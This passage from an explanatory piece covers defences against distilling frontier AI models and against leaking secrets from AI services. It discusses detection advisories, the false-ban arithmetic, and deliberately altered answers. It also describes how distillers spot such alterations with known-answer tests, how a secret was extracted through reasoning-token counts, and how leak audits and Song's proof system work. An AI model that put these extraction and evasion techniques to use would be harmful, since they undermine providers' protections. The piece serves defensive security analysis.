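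In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want AI companies to share what they find, because distillation campaigns use several providers and switch routes automatically when blocked. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that competing laboratories have no established way to share findings at this level, and that the agencies don't specify who should organise the sharing or how the law would protect participants.

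Bans often work only temporarily. According to Anthropic, resellers replace each banned account with a new one. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers have often evaded existing systems for detecting model extraction.

When most accounts are honest, false alarms can outnumber correct detections, as they can in membership inference when members are rare. If a provider had a hypothetical total of 10 million accounts and 24,000 were fraudulent, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the honest accounts would lead it to ban nearly 100,000 honest customers. Requiring stronger evidence before a ban would spare many of those customers but let more distillers continue.

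### Answers altered to hinder copying

The agencies also recommend that providers subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, different but still correct reasoning, and variations in style. The provider would not tell the account holder, since a distiller who knew could switch accounts, but it would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes to the answers they receive.

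Providers can't easily make an answer less useful to a student model without making it worse for a person. In the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini described earlier, even invented reasoning improved a student, so giving the student a different but correct version of the reasoning may do it little harm. Shallower reasoning would probably hurt the student more, but it would also worsen the answers for any honest customer the provider had flagged by mistake.

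Larger changes are also easier to detect. Suppose a model normally solves 90% of a set of problems, and the provider lowers this to 80% for suspected accounts. A distiller can submit 200 problems with known answers. The unaltered model would solve about 180, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a score of 160 would stand out. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies they accuse already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

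In February 2026 Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. It gave no figures for how well they worked or how much they reduced quality, and without both it is impossible to say whether this defence is worthwhile. The defence has a drawback even when it works, because, as SecureWorld notes, any heavy user who has read about the policy may now wonder whether their own answers are worse than they should be.

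### Auditing for leaks

An operator can look for leaks by applying the noninterference test to a working service. The operator sets up two copies that differ only in the secret, sends both the same queries, and compares everything a user could observe, including status codes, response lengths, delays, token counts and the bill. Language model outputs and network delays also vary by chance, so the operator should compare two copies with the same secret as a baseline. Differences caused by the secret should be larger than those in the baseline.

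Such a test can miss rare events. If an error never appears in 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who sends a million requests would see it about 3,000 times.

An auditor can also miss an observable that nobody thought to record. Xu and colleagues used a language model to search for such observables on iPhones. The model proposed ways to measure the system's activity, and a second process checked whether an ordinary app could use each one and whether it revealed anything. Of 80 proposals, 39 passed, all previously unreported. An attack that used none of the channels described in earlier studies still identified apps with 95.0% accuracy and websites with 90.1%, so blocking the known leaks would have done little to prevent it. The search cost about 22 cents per batch of ten proposals.

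Some leakage is part of the service, so an audit needs a standard for what is acceptable. An operator can set one by publishing a list of what the interface may reveal and treating any other leak as a fault. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives such a list for a system that lets a provider prove which model produced a response without revealing the model's weights, hidden instructions or hidden reasoning. Customers could use these proofs to check for the substituted models discussed earlier.

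Song's list allows an observer to see public information about model updates and outages, as well as what commercial APIs already return, such as the visible response, stream timing, and the counts of reasoning and cached tokens. It excludes, for example, a running count of all requests, because customers could use it to measure one another's activity. To keep the proofs from leaking anything else, Song makes them all the same size and releases them at fixed deadlines, even if they are ready earlier.

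Song's list shows what the system doesn't protect. Green extracted a secret by making the number of reasoning tokens depend on it. That number is on the list, so the same attack would be possible without breaking the system's guarantee.

In Song, a missing proof could also leak information about the hidden prompt. The checks allow for small rounding errors in the model's arithmetic, but the provider couldn't prove an honest computation that exceeded the allowance. Suppose this happened on average once in 2²⁰ requests (about a million) with one hidden prompt and never with another. After that many requests, an attacker would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure under the first prompt and no chance under the second. Announcing an outage after each failure would still leak information, because the outages would depend on the hidden computation. Song therefore sets the allowance so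 that an honest computation always passes, as long as the provider's software keeps its rounding errors within declared limits.

That condition is easy to break. In one test on the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of the 3,024 results checked fell outside the limits with a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A provider would have to change this setting or allow larger errors, and allowing larger errors would make cheating easier to hide.

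The proofs also take a lot of computation. One for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Song has not yet proved that the faster version used in that test reveals nothing beyond the list.
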